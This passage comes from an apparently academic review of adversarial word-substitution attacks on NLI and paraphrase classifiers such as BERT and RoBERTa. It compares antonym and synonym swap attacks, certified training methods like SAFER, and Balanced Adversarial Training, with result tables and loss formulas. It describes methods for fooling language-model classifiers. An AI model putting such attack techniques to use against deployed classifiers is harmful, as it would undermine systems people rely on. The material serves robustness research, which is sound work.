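Training changes a classifier in response to its errors on the training examples. If shared words and the general topic are enough to get those examples right, ignoring a word like "sameness" causes no errors. To learn to use such words, the classifier needs training pairs that are nearly identical to others but have a different label.

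McCoy and colleagues found that 2,158 of MultiNLI's 392,702 training pairs support the overlap shortcut and only 261 contradict it. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A classifier could get these right by treating the missing "not" as a sign of contradiction and still use the shortcut for other pairs, but an antonym swap offers no such cue. These counts cover only hypotheses made entirely from the premise's words, so they are indirect evidence about antonyms, which add a new word.

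McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 pairs built like those in HANS to the training data, an increase of about 8%. BERT's score rose to nearly 100% on every part of HANS, and its accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI pairs did not fall, so the network had already been capable of the task. But what it learned was sometimes narrow. In one experiment, the researchers left out the passive sentences whose correct label was entailment but kept those labelled non-entailment. BERT then scored 0% on the missing kind, which it had previously got right, probably because it had learned to treat every passive premise as a sign of non-entailment.

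#### Breaking NLI

*Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences* provides the most direct evidence about single words. Glockner and colleagues took premises from SNLI's training data and made each hypothesis by replacing one word or short phrase in the premise. They used only replacement words that occurred in that training data, so unfamiliar words could not explain a model's failures. The set has 8,193 pairs, of which 7,164 are contradictions, and they estimate human accuracy at 94.1%.

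They tested three neural networks from before BERT, along with KIM, a version of ESIM that also receives WordNet's word relations. All four trained on SNLI:

| Test pairs | Decomposable Attention | ESIM | Residual encoder | KIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI test | 84.7% | 87.9% | 86.0% | 88.6% |
| Whole new set | 51.9% | 65.6% | 62.2% | 83.5% |
| Antonyms from websites for English learners (1,147) | 41.6% | 70.4% | 58.2% | 86.5% |
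| Antonyms from WordNet (706) | 55.1% | 74.6% | 67.9% | 78.8% |
| Synonyms (894) | 97.5% | 99.7% | 86.1% | 92.1% |

The high scores on synonyms probably don't show much knowledge of synonyms. A simple rule that looked up the two words in WordNet got only 70.5% of these pairs right. Glockner and colleagues suspect that the networks did better because they tend to predict entailment whenever two sentences share most of their words. That prediction is right for synonyms but wrong for antonyms.

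They also grouped ESIM's results by how many contradictions in the training data had the original word in the premise and its replacement in the hypothesis:

| Training contradictions with this word pair | ESIM's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40.2% |
| 1–4 | 70.6% |
| 5–9 | 91.4% |
| 10–49 | 92.1% |
| 50–99 | 97.5% |
| 100 or more | 98.5% |

Even a handful of examples was associated with a large improvement. Frequent pairs may also be easier for other reasons, so the table alone doesn't prove that the examples caused the improvement. But it is consistent with the HANS experiment, where McCoy and colleagues added the examples themselves.

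The Decomposable Attention model was less accurate when the two words had more similar vectors. Its accuracy fell from 46.2% when their cosine similarity was between 0.5 and 0.6 to 20.2% when it was above 0.9. This model's word vectors stay fixed during training, so training can't separate the vectors of contrasting words as it can in ESIM. Both tables cover contradictions of every kind, including pairs such as "Mexico" and "Peru", and don't give separate figures for antonyms.

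### The antonymy stress test

In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) built an antonym test for classifiers trained on MultiNLI. Each hypothesis repeats the premise with one word replaced by an antonym. For example, the premise "The Joint Venture had justified itself by failure" is paired with the same sentence ending in "success". The intended label is always contradiction. The test has 1,561 pairs from genres in the training data and 1,734 from other genres.

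Aspillaga and colleagues later ran the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet on the same pairs. The two BiLSTMs in the table are older networks without BERT's kind of pre-training:

| Classifier | Ordinary MultiNLI | Antonyms, familiar kinds of text | Antonyms, other kinds of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM | 70.2% | 13.2% | 9.8% |
| Stacked BiLSTM | 74.2% | 15.1% | 19.3% |
| BERT | 86.0% | 64.6% | 59.2% |
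| RoBERTa | 90.0% | 63.9% | 59.2% |
| XLNet | 89.2% | 74.7% | 70.9% |

The older networks did far worse than the 33% expected from random guessing among three labels. Most errors in the original test were false predictions of entailment, which Naik and colleagues attribute to word overlap. Aspillaga and colleagues think pre-training on a large and varied body of text explains the improvement of about 50 percentage points. Pre-training exposes a model to many more words in context, so it depends less on the NLI data to learn their meanings.

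Some of the remaining errors are due to wrong labels. Naik and colleagues checked the labels and found 86% of them correct, so a perfect classifier would score only about 86%. BERT still scores more than 20 points below that.

BERT does much better on Breaking NLI. *Adversarial Analysis of Natural Language Inference Systems* (2019) reports 92.2% for the base version and 94.2% for the large version, about the same as the human estimate. The difference is probably because Breaking NLI describes simple everyday scenes, and because crowd workers had removed its ungrammatical pairs and corrected its labels. The dataset also contains many easy categories, such as colours, so the overall score may overstate how well BERT handles antonyms.

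Smaller pre-trained models are still less accurate when an edit changes the label. In *From Superficial Patterns to Semantic Understanding* (2025), a small version of ELECTRA scored 89.8% on SNLI but 74.9% on hypotheses that had been automatically edited to change the label, sometimes with antonyms. Word overlap was the most common source of error.

### Why a good test score doesn't stop the attack

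BERT classifies 92% of Breaking NLI correctly, yet the antonym attack succeeded on 57% of the MultiNLI pairs that Chen and colleagues counted. One possible reason is that the attack can try several swaps on each pair. If each swap had an independent 8% chance of success, matching BERT's error rate on Breaking NLI, five attempts would succeed 34% of the time. Reaching 57% would take about ten attempts, and few sentences contain ten words with usable antonyms.

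With BERT's error rate of about 35% on the stress test, two attempts would be enough to reach 58%. Both calculations overestimate the attacker's success because they count every error as a success, including a wrong switch to "neutral", which would defeat the attack.

Repeated attempts therefore can't close the gap with Breaking NLI unless the attacker's swaps are harder than the ones in that set, and they probably are. Glockner and colleagues chose words that occur in the training data, half of them at least 150 times. An attacker can use any antonym in WordNet, including rare ones such as "sameness". If BERT is like ESIM, it will do worst on pairs of words that its training data never contrasted. Pre-training should help, but the stress test suggests that it doesn't fully make up for the missing contrasts.

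The sentences also differ, because in both test sets the hypothesis is the premise with one word replaced by its antonym, while the attack usually starts from a paraphrase of the premise. If the premise mentions a man napping on a bench and the hypothesis changes from "A man is asleep" to "A man is awake", the classifier has to connect "awake" with "napping", which is not its listed antonym. A classifier could learn thousands of antonym pairs from near copies and still miss this contradiction.

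Finally, some but probably not all of the 57% are swaps that didn't change the correct label. Human checkers would have removed these from a curated set.

Researchers could find out how much rare word pairs contribute with fairly little work. They could rerun the attack with Chen and colleagues' code, have people remove the invalid swaps, and sort the rest by how often the training data contrast the two words. If missing training examples are the main cause, the attack's success rate should be high for pairs that never appear in contradictions and fall sharply after the first few examples, as ESIM's error rate did. If it stays high even for common pairs such as "asleep" and "awake", word overlap or the difficulty of matching words across a paraphrase would be a better explanation.

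## How training against synonym swaps affects antonym attacks

Ordinary training does little to make a classifier sensitive to a single word being replaced by its antonym. Training against synonym swaps may make it even less sensitive, because the classifier is trained to keep the same prediction when words are replaced. Chen and colleagues tested this and found that a training method called SAFER raised the antonym attack's success rate on all four of their datasets. Another method, A2T, mostly did not raise it.

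### Distance-oracle misalignment

The theory behind this experiment comes from research on images. Tramèr and colleagues asked what a measure of distance would have to be like for "small" edits never to change the label. Take any input *x*, any input *x*₁ with the same gold label, and any input *x*₂ with a different one. The distance is aligned with the labelling oracle if, in every such case,

dist(*x*, *x*₁) < dist(*x*, *x*₂)

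The distance measure and the oracle, which gives the correct label, are misaligned if any change that alters the correct label is closer to the original than one that preserves it. For text, Chen and colleagues look for antonym swaps that change the correct label but are closer to the original than synonym rewrites that preserve it.

Such cases are easy to find if distance means the number of words changed. Suppose a classifier correctly labels "How can I quickly increase my typing speed?" and "What helps people type faster?" as duplicates. Here are two edits to the first question:

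| Edited question | Words changed | Gold label |
|---|---|---|
| "How can I rapidly boost my typing pace?" | 3 | Duplicate |
| "How can I quickly decrease my typing speed?" | 1 | Non-duplicate |

Robust training teaches the classifier to give the same prediction for every text within a radius *ε* of an input *x*. The distance from *x* to the nearest text with a different gold label is *ε*\*(*x*), which is one word in this example. A radius below *ε*\* excludes the "decrease" question, but it also excludes the three-word rewrite, so a synonym attack may still work. A radius of three words protects the rewrite, but it also trains the classifier to call the "decrease" question a duplicate, and the better the training works, the more likely that mistake becomes.

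No robustness radius handles both synonym and antonym swaps correctly. The problem is worse for text than for images because the smallest change to a text is a whole word, while an image can change by a tiny amount. If a model is guaranteed to keep its prediction under any one-word change, it will also keep it when an antonym swap changes the correct label.

A better distance would solve the problem, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a fully aligned one is as hard as the classification task itself. With such a distance, you could classify every input correctly by storing one example of each class and giving each new input the label of the nearest example. Conversely, a perfect classifier gives you an aligned distance, which is 0 between inputs with the same label and 1 between all others. Their definition of alignment compares all inputs, not only small edits, so the proof doesn't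 rule out a distance that works well enough for edits of a few words.

One way to avoid the problem is to train only on swaps from a synonym list. The classifier can then learn to accept "rapidly", "boost" and "pace" as substitutes without also accepting "decrease", which isn't on the list. If the lists were perfect, the argument above would not imply a trade-off. If antonym errors rise anyway, either the lists contain words that change the label, or the classifier has become less sensitive to words that aren't on them.

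### The study of handwritten digits

Tramèr and colleagues tested their theory on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, because it was the only image dataset for which researchers had trained strongly robust classifiers. For each of 100 images, a program searched slightly rotated, shifted or resized pictures of other digits for the one closest to the original. It then altered the original to make it more like that picture, within a fixed limit. Under the looser of two brightness limits, each pixel could change by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. One of the researchers also edited 50 images by hand.

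Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unmodified. They agreed unanimously on 98 out of 100 unmodified digits. With the 0.4 limit, at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new digit for 37% of the program's images and 88% of the handmade ones.

The researchers then ran a certified classifier on these images. Its developers had proved that it would keep the correct label for at least 87% of the test images under any pixel changes within the 0.4 limit. On the program's images, its predictions matched the original labels 96% of the time but the human labels only 63% of the time (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the handmade images, its predictions matched the human labels 12% of the time. The proof is mathematically correct, but it treats the original label as correct for every edited image.

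The classifier seems to have been wrong about nearly every image whose label had changed. Of the program's images, people saw a new digit in 37%, and the classifier agreed with them on 63%. For the handmade images, the figures were 88% and 12%. In both sets, the classifier's rate of agreement with people equaled the share of images where the attack had failed.

Classifiers without a defence did better. On the images in which people saw a new digit, again with the 0.4 limit, an undefended classifier agreed with them 51% of the time. Binary-ABS, which was designed to resist small changes, agreed 8% of the time, although it was among the most robust classifiers in the usual tests. When Tramèr and colleagues trained classifiers against larger and larger changes, agreement with people kept falling.

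The insensitivity also extended beyond the changes used in training. Classifiers trained against brightness changes of up to 0.2 did worse than an undefended one on edits of 0.3 or more, but their resistance to ordinary fickle attacks did not extend beyond the training limit. If text classifiers behave the same way, synonym training could make them ignore antonyms even when no antonym appears on the synonym lists.

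### Overly-robust features

A classifier can ignore changes in meaning and still do well on test data. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to overly-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label in a particular dataset and are hard to alter with a small edit, but do not determine the label. In MNIST, for example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign that a digit is an 8. Small changes in brightness barely affect this count, but the amount of ink does not make a digit an 8.

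They also give a mathematical example, which works like this in simplified form. Suppose each input has two features:

- *x*₁ is either +0.5 or −0.5, and its sign is the gold label.
- *x*₂ is either +1 or −1. In the wider world it has almost nothing to do with the label, but in a tidied-up dataset its sign matches the label 99% of the time.

An attacker may change each feature by up to 0.99, which is enough to reverse the sign of *x*₁ but not of *x*₂. If we assume that the label stays the same, a classifier that uses only *x*₁ fails under attack. One that uses only *x*₂ appears to be 99% accurate whatever the attacker does, so robust training favours it. But the attacker can change the true label by reversing the sign of *x*₁, and a classifier that uses only *x*₂ will still make the same prediction.

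The general topic of a text may be a feature of this kind, though this is a guess. "How can I rapidly boost my typing pace?" and the version with "decrease" are both still about typing speed. A classifier that relied more on the topic and less on individual words would resist synonym swaps. It could also do well on ordinary test data, where few labels depend on one reversed word.

### SAFER and A2T

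Certified robust training aims for a guarantee that no edit from a stated set can change the prediction. Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, introduced a version that works with any text classifier, including BERT:

1. For each word, list the synonyms that an attacker may use.
2. Build a larger set of up to 100 replacement words, connected to the original by chains of synonyms.
3. During training, replace every word with a random choice from its set, which includes the word itself, and keep the original label.
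4. To classify a new text, make many copies with random replacements, run the classifier on each copy, and choose the label with the most votes.

The guarantee relies on the overlap between replacement sets. If an attacker changes "quickly" to "rapidly", the two words have mostly the same possible replacements, so the random copies look much the same as before. Let *q*ᵢ be the smallest overlap between the set for word *i* and the set for any of its synonyms, as a share of the set. Even if the attacker changes every word, no label's share of the votes can move by more than

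*q* = 1 − *q*₁*q*₂…*q*ₙ

The prediction is therefore safe if the winning label leads the runner-up by more than 2*q*. If two words each have an overlap of 0.9 and all the others overlap completely, *q* is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, so a lead of more than 38 percentage points is enough. In practice, Ye and colleagues estimate the votes from a sample of copies, so the guarantee holds with high probability.

On IMDB film reviews, BERT with SAFER had a certified accuracy of 87.35%, meaning it was right on that share of reviews and provably stayed right after any permitted swaps. Ordinary BERT was right on 91% of the unaltered reviews but only 20.1% after a TextFooler attack.

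Chen and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa with SAFER's random replacements for 15 epochs (passes through the training data) and ran both attacks after each epoch. They report attack success rates rather than certified accuracy, so their results measure the effects of the training and don't test the guarantee.

A2T, short for "Attacking to Training", is the method of Yoo and Qi. It trains on swaps that fool the current model instead of random ones. After one epoch of normal training, the program attacks the training texts until it has enough successful examples to equal 20% of the dataset. It looks for replacements among counter-fitted word vectors, which keep antonyms apart, and rejects any that change the part of speech or make the sentence too different in meaning. The model then trains on the original texts *x* and the edited texts *x*′, with the same labels *y*, to minimise

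*L*(*x*, *y*) + *L*(*x*′, *y*)

where *L* measures the model's error. Yoo and Qi repeat this for three epochs, with new attacks each time. A2T is the milder treatment, since the model still sees every original text and the edited ones have passed a check on their meaning. SAFER can replace every word in a text at once, with no check on the resulting sentence.

### The effect of SAFER on antonym attacks

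The table gives the success rates of both attacks with ordinary training and with SAFER. The ± figures are standard deviations across three training runs.

| Dataset and classifier | Antonym attack, ordinary | Antonym attack, SAFER | Synonym attack, ordinary | Synonym attack, SAFER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI, BERT | 57.5 ± 0.1% | 63.3 ± 1.6% | 36.6 ± 0.3% | 10.6 ± 0.2% |
| MultiNLI, RoBERTa | 55.9 ± 0.5% | 67.2 ± 2.2% | 30.9 ± 0.5% | 10.0 ± 0.3% |
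| Quora, BERT | 44.9 ± 1.2% | 50.1 ± 0.4% | 21.2 ± 0.4% | 4.8 ± 0.2% |
| Quora, RoBERTa | 40.5 ± 0.7% | 46.1 ± 1.4% | 18.9 ± 0.1% | 4.9 ± 0.5% |
| MRPC, BERT | 67.8 ± 1.7% | 77.2 ± 4.3% | 8.2 ± 0.3% | 3.2 ± 0.3% |
| SNLI, BERT | 69.9 ± 0.2% | 72.1 ± 0.6% | 27.5 ± 0.2% | 4.2 ± 0.1% |

The antonym attack became more successful in all six rows, each time by more than the sum of the two standard deviations. Three runs is a small sample, but chance alone is unlikely to have produced this pattern. The MRPC result after SAFER is the least precise, with a spread of more than four points.

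The size of the effect varies a lot. RoBERTa's rate on MultiNLI rose by 11 percentage points, almost twice as much as BERT's. Chen and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa's different pre-training may be the reason, but they don't test this. On SNLI, the rise was only about two points, while the success of synonym attacks fell by 23.

In most rows, SAFER prevented many more synonym errors than it added antonym errors. The comparison slightly favors SAFER because the synonym attack used the same word lists as the training. Someone who tested only accuracy and synonym attacks would see almost nothing wrong. With SAFER, BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI fell from 84.0% to 83.8%, and RoBERTa's fell from 87.7% to 86.2%.

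#### How much of the rise is real

Some of the rise could come from correct behaviour. When a swap doesn't change the gold label, a classifier trained to ignore harmless edits should keep its prediction more often, which would raise the measured success rate without any new errors.

This effect could explain most of the rise on SNLI. In the earlier example, 20% of the swaps were invalid and the classifier already kept its prediction on 90% of those, so the effect could add at most two points. That is about the size of the rise on SNLI but much less than the other rises. If 40% of the swaps were invalid and the classifier initially kept its prediction on 85% of those, the effect could add up to six points. That would be enough to explain BERT's rise on MultiNLI and both rises on Quora, but not RoBERTa's 11-point rise on MultiNLI. These percentages are invented, and finding the real ones would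 require people to label the swapped texts.

Longer training is another possible cause. Chen and colleagues trained with SAFER for 15 epochs but don't say how long they trained the ordinary models. Training ordinary models for 15 epochs as well would show whether the length of training matters.

Still, consistent with a trade-off, the synonym attack becomes less successful during SAFER training while the antonym attack becomes more successful. Reducing the batch size, the number of examples the model processes before each update, shifted both success rates in the same directions on MultiNLI and Quora. Chen and colleagues think that small batches may cause the model to overfit to the synonym examples. Small batches also mean more updates per epoch, so the effect may simply come from additional training.

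Chen and colleagues attribute the trade-off to distance-oracle misalignment but don't report the distances that would show it. They plot the internal representations of 500 MultiNLI examples in two dimensions, where both synonym and antonym edits lie close to the original texts. This is true with ordinary training as well as with SAFER, so the plots don't show that SAFER created the problem or made it worse.

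### Where the trade-off is weak or absent

A2T also made the classifiers more robust to synonyms, but it had a very different effect on antonym attacks:

| Dataset and classifier | Antonym attack, ordinary | Antonym attack, A2T | Synonym attack, ordinary | Synonym attack, A2T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI, BERT | 57.5% | 56.5% | 36.6% | 21.7% |
| MultiNLI, RoBERTa | 55.9% | 56.8% | 30.9% | 19.8% |
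| Quora, BERT | 44.9% | 36.3% | 21.2% | 14.7% |
| Quora, RoBERTa | 40.5% | 42.4% | 18.9% | 13.0% |

On MultiNLI, the antonym attack's success rate changed by only about one point, in opposite directions for the two classifiers. For BERT on Quora, it fell by nearly nine points, so A2T improved robustness to both synonym swaps and antonym attacks. That fall is large compared with the spread of about one point for ordinary training, but the A2T figures have no standard deviations and seem to come from single runs. The result needs repeating, especially since RoBERTa's rate on the same data rose by two points.

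Chen and colleagues describe both SAFER and A2T as more vulnerable to obstinate examples. Both are more vulnerable than Chen and colleagues' own training method, but A2T isn't generally more vulnerable than ordinary training.

On MultiNLI, A2T achieved a little over half of SAFER's reduction in successful synonym attacks, but antonym errors did not grow in proportion. A proportional increase would have raised the antonym error rate by about three points for BERT and six for RoBERTa. Instead, the rate fell by one point for BERT and rose by one for RoBERTa. So either the harm begins only once a classifier is very robust to synonyms, or something about SAFER's training causes it.

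The results for negation are mixed too. Chen and colleagues found that on Quora, SAFER made their negation attack more successful as synonym attacks became less successful. On MultiNLI, they found no significant trade-off, possibly because words such as "not" have few synonyms, so SAFER rarely replaces them and the classifier can keep using them. But that doesn't explain why Quora is different. MultiNLI classifiers may have learned to treat negation as a sign of contradiction, which could protect them from the negation attack, but nobody has checked.

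### Whether SAFER trained on antonyms

A simpler explanation for the trade-off may be that some of the synonyms used in training were actually antonyms. Chen and colleagues describe the training synonyms as nearest neighbours among GloVe word vectors, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. If opposites with similar vectors, such as "east" and "west", passed this threshold, SAFER would have replaced one with the other during training and kept the old label, which would have trained the model to ignore antonym swaps.

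In the original version of SAFER, Ye and colleagues applied counter-fitting and another adjustment to the GloVe vectors before looking for synonyms, so that antonyms would be far apart. Chen and colleagues write that they adopted the same substitution method, but their description of the experiment mentions only GloVe and the threshold of 0.8. They may have made the adjustments without mentioning them. The code that Jia (2019) released for *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, an earlier certified method, uses ordinary GloVe vectors as the classifier's input and a separate file of counter-fitted neighbours for the swaps. The code for Chen and colleagues' experiments would show which vectors they used.

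If they did use counter-fitted vectors, the lists probably contained few of the antonyms that the attack later used. Counter-fitting pushes known antonyms well below the threshold, and it takes some of them from WordNet, as the attack does.

However, Ye and colleagues' replacement sets are wider than their synonym lists. A chain such as "large", "sizeable", "moderate", "modest", "small" (an invented example) could connect two opposites even though each step looks harmless. Ye and colleagues had good reason to use wide sets, since raising the limit from 20 words to 100 increased the certified accuracy of a small neural network on film reviews from 65.6% to 81.2%, with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy. At 1,000 words, ordinary accuracy fell from 88% to 68%, which suggests that many replacements no longer preserved the meaning. Chen and colleagues mention only nearest neighbours, so their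 sets may not include chains.

A bad replacement can do harm even if it isn't an antonym. In a blog post about the research, Chen notes that synonym swaps may fail to preserve the gold label, and gives this as a reason to expect a trade-off in text. Small errors add up when SAFER replaces many words at once. If each replacement had an independent 3% chance of changing the label (another invented figure), a text with 20 replaced words would keep its label only 54% of the time. Nearly half of the training copies would then train the classifier to ignore changes that alter the correct label.

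A2T's results fit this explanation, because its swaps come from counter-fitted vectors and pass a check on the whole sentence. But the results would also fit if A2T were only a milder form of adversarial training, so we can't tell from them which explanation is right.

Evidence from a method without synonym lists suggests that bad lists are not the whole story. Wang, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *CLINE*, tested FreeLB, which makes small changes to the word vectors during training instead of replacing words. They compared accuracy on TextFooler's adversarial examples with accuracy on texts that people had edited to change the label:

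| Dataset and classifier | TextFooler examples: ordinary, FreeLB | Label-changing edits: ordinary, FreeLB |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB, BERT | 88.7%, 91.9% | 89.8%, 87.7% |
| IMDB, RoBERTa | 93.9%, 95.2% | 93.0%, 92.6% |
| SNLI, BERT | 48.6%, 56.1% | 73.0%, 71.4% |
| SNLI, RoBERTa | 55.1%, 58.1% | 75.2%, 74.6% |

Accuracy on the label-changing edits fell in all four cases, by 0.4 to 2.1 points. These drops are small and reported without a measure of spread, so the RoBERTa results in particular could be noise. But the labels are more reliable than those of automatic antonym swaps, and no antonym can have entered the training through a synonym list. Antonyms could still have an indirect effect, since moving a word's vector slightly may bring it closer to its antonym's vector.

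Wang and colleagues also looked at reviews that ordinary BERT classified correctly and the FreeLB version got wrong. In one, the reviewer remembers the Muppets as a childhood favourite but dislikes this film, hopes today's children will come to prefer the early Muppets, and doesn't recommend the film to adults who know the subject. The FreeLB model classified the review as positive. Wang and colleagues suggest it may have treated the few negative phrases as noise.

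Researchers could easily test the rival explanation by removing every WordNet antonym from SAFER's replacement sets, training again, and checking whether the antonym attack still becomes more successful. They could also split the existing results by whether the training sets contained the antonym used in the attack. If attack success rose only for antonyms in those sets, better replacement sets would fix most of the problem. If it rose for the others too, the classifiers would be generalising from synonyms to antonyms, much as the digit classifiers became insensitive to changes outside their training limit.

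### Newer certified methods

Some recent methods drop the synonym lists and guarantee the same prediction after any edit up to a certain size, which makes the problem of misalignment much more direct. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024), in *CERT-ED*, cover every way of inserting, deleting or replacing a limited number of words. Their classifier makes many copies of a text, deletes most of the words at random from each, and takes a vote. If *p* is the chance of deleting a word, and *μ*₁ and *μ*₂ are the vote shares of the winning label and the runner-up (with a margin for sampling error), the prediction is safe against

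*r* = log*ₚ* [(2 + *μ*₂ − *μ*₁) / 2]

edits, rounded down. With *p* = 0.9 and a vote of 90% to 10%, *r* is 4.

This method limits how much any one word can affect the prediction. If each copy loses 90% of its words, a replaced word appears in only a tenth of the copies, so changing it can change at most a tenth of the votes. Adding a "not" that reverses the correct label therefore won't change the prediction unless the vote was already close.

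On IMDB reviews, the median guarantee covered two edits, which could include changing "good" to "bad" or inserting "not". Two such edits often won't change the overall opinion of a review of average length (231 words), but one would often change the correct label of an NLI pair or a short question. Accuracy on unedited IMDB reviews fell from 93.5% to 88.3%, the largest loss in the five datasets. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because sentiment can depend on single words such as "not". They also compare methods by how many different texts a guarantee covers, counting more as better, and they include texts whose gold label has changed.

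In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) trained a classifier whose predictions provably stay the same under small character edits. On AG-News, a dataset of news articles sorted by topic, the classifier was correct and provably stable under any one-character edit for 38.8% of articles, and under any two-character edit for 13.9%. Two character edits can turn "increase" into "decrease" or "install" into "uninstall". The guarantee does little harm in topic classification, where an antonym rarely changes the label, but a classifier that detects duplicate questions would have to ignore these reversals to meet it. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of certified methods, still presents character edit distance as a principled basis for guarantees about text.

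*NLP Verification* (2024) more directly addresses the mismatch between distance and meaning, which it calls the embedding gap. Its method builds the guaranteed region around rewordings of a sentence instead of a purely geometric shape, and it proposes that researchers measure and report how well such regions match meaning. No study of certified robustness from 2024 to 2026 seems to have repeated the SAFER comparison with antonym swaps whose new labels people have checked.

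## Training models to react to antonyms

The obvious way to make a model react to antonyms is to train it on antonym swaps as well as synonym swaps. However, the correct label after an antonym swap is hard to determine automatically.

### Making the old reply less likely

Niu and Bansal got around this in their dialogue experiment by penalising the old reply instead of specifying a new one. Let *s* be the original conversation, *a* the version with antonyms, and *t* a reply. *P*(*t* | *s*) is the probability that the model gives to reply *t* after conversation *s*. The penalty, called a max-margin loss, is

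max(0, *M* + log *P*(*t* | *a*) − log *P*(*t* | *s*))

Niu and Bansal set the margin *M* to 0.1, so the reply only has to be about 10.5% more probable after the original conversation than after the edited one for the penalty to fall to zero (*e*^0.1 ≈ 1.105). They added the penalty to the ordinary training loss, so the model also kept learning to answer the original messages.

Using the human reply as *t* had no effect on a fully trained model, because that reply was already more probable after the original conversation. Niu and Bansal therefore used the model's own reply to *s*, which changes during training and so keeps providing new examples.

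| Input and training | VHRED: activity, entity F1 | Reranking-RL: activity, entity F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Antonyms, before | 5.85, 3.56 | 5.68, 3.70 |
| Antonyms, after | 5.43, 3.43 | 5.30, 2.95 |
| Normal, before | 5.94, 3.52 | 5.67, 3.73 |
| Normal, after | 5.98, 3.56 | 5.80, 3.71 |

As in the earlier test, lower scores are better on the antonym input. VHRED's activity score on that input fell by about 7%, and its scores on normal input didn't get worse. Training on negated messages had a larger effect, lowering VHRED's activity score on negated input from 6.06 to 5.01. This may be because "not" is a single recurring word, which is easier to detect than thousands of different antonyms.

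A lower score shows that the replies changed, but not that they improved. Before training, VHRED answered both "You have it to be used" and "You refuse it to be used" with "you have a lot of RAM". Afterwards, it answered the second with "I don't know. I don't use it much." A model that gave an evasive reply whenever it detected an antonym would also score well.

Niu and Bansal also repeated the training with random conversations instead of the antonym versions, to see whether the loss alone could explain the better scores on normal input. This did not significantly improve those scores, so the antonyms seem to have helped. They don't report how this control model responded to antonyms, so it is unclear whether the model needed antonym examples to become sensitive to them.

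### Balanced Adversarial Training

Chen and colleagues apply a similar idea to classifiers in Balanced Adversarial Training (BAT). A classifier turns each sentence pair into a list of numbers, its representation, before choosing a label. BAT uses contrastive learning to train the classifier so that the representation of a synonym-edited pair is close to that of the original pair, and the representation of an antonym-edited pair is far from it.

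The training program draws synonyms and antonyms at random from word lists and doesn't check whether an edit fools the classifier. The losses use these symbols:

- *x* is the original pair, *x*_f the synonym-edited pair and *x*_o the antonym-edited pair.
- *d*(*x*, *x*_f) and *d*(*x*, *x*_o) are the distances between their representations and that of the original.
- *m* is the margin, the extra distance that the antonym edit should have.
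- *α* and *β* are weights for the synonym and antonym edits.

The pairwise version treats the two edits separately:

*L*_pair = *α* *d*(*x*, *x*_f) + *β* max(0, *m* − *d*(*x*, *x*_o))

The first term grows as the synonym edit moves away from the original. The second penalises an antonym edit only if it is closer than *m*.

The triplet version compares the two edits with each other. Its goal is for the antonym edit to be further away than the synonym edit by at least *m*, so that *d*(*x*, *x*_o) ≥ *d*(*x*, *x*_f) + *m*. The loss is the amount by which the classifier misses this goal:

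*L*_triplet = max(0, *d*(*x*, *x*_f) + *m* − *d*(*x*, *x*_o))

Chen and colleagues add one of these losses to the ordinary classification loss, −log *f*(*y* | *x*), where *f*(*y* | *x*) is the probability the classifier gives to the correct label *y*. (The published formula leaves out the minus sign.) Another weight, *λ*, controls how much the triplet loss counts. If a pair has no usable synonym or antonym, Chen and colleagues set the corresponding term to zero.

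For BERT on MultiNLI, the best settings were *m* = 1, *α* = 1 and *β* = 1.2. With these values, two invented cases work out as follows:

| Synonym distance | Antonym distance | Pairwise loss | Triplet loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 + 1.2 × 0.8 = 1.26 | 0.3 + 1 − 0.2 = 1.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 + 1.2 × 0.1 = 0.22 | 0.1 + 1 − 0.9 = 0.20 |

In the first case, the antonym edit is closer to the original than the synonym edit is, which is the misalignment BAT is meant to correct. Both losses are much lower in the second case, where the synonym edit is closer.

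If distances lie between 0 and 1 and *m* is 1, neither maximum has any effect, and the triplet loss equals the pairwise loss with *α* = *β* = 1. Any difference in their results would then come from the weights or from chance.

Chen and colleagues describe *d* as cosine similarity, but that can't be literally right, because minimising the loss would then push synonym edits away and pull antonym edits closer. They presumably used one minus the cosine similarity, as Mrkšić and colleagues did for counter-fitting. In that case, *d* can exceed 1 when the similarity is negative, and the two versions of the loss differ. The pairwise loss stops pushing an antonym edit away at a distance of 1, while the triplet loss may push it further. The released code would show which formula they used.

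### Results

The table compares ordinary training with the triplet version of BAT. Each cell gives the figure for ordinary training first.

| Dataset and classifier | Antonym attack success | Synonym attack success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI, BERT | 57.5% → 34.3% | 36.6% → 25.7% | 84.0% → 84.7% |
| MultiNLI, RoBERTa | 55.9% → 33.0% | 30.9% → 27.5% | 87.7% → 87.4% |
| Quora, BERT | 44.9% → 16.2% | 21.2% → 15.7% | 90.8% → 90.8% |
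| Quora, RoBERTa | 40.5% → 13.0% | 18.9% → 16.9% | 91.2% → 91.0% |
| MRPC, BERT | 67.8% → 45.2% | 8.2% → 6.6% | 85.4% → 85.1% |
| SNLI, BERT | 69.9% → 44.2% | 27.5% → 15.5% | 90.8% → 90.7% |

Both attacks became less successful in every row, and accuracy hardly changed. The antonym attack's success rate fell by 23 to 29 percentage points, far more than the variation between training runs, though the RoBERTa result on Quora seems to come from a single run. The rate also fell, from 58.6% to 34.6%, on kinds of text absent from the MultiNLI training data.

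The pairwise version usually did a little worse. The gap was largest on SNLI, where it reduced antonym success only to 54.0%.

Batch size affected SAFER's trade-off but made no consistent difference to BAT. BAT's balance between the two kinds of error did depend on the weights. Increasing *α*, which pulls synonym edits closer, made the antonym attack more successful, and increasing *β* made the synonym attack slightly more successful. Chen and colleagues seem to have chosen the weights and margin by testing them against these same attacks, so BAT's results probably look a little better than they would on fresh data.

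#### The cost in synonym robustness

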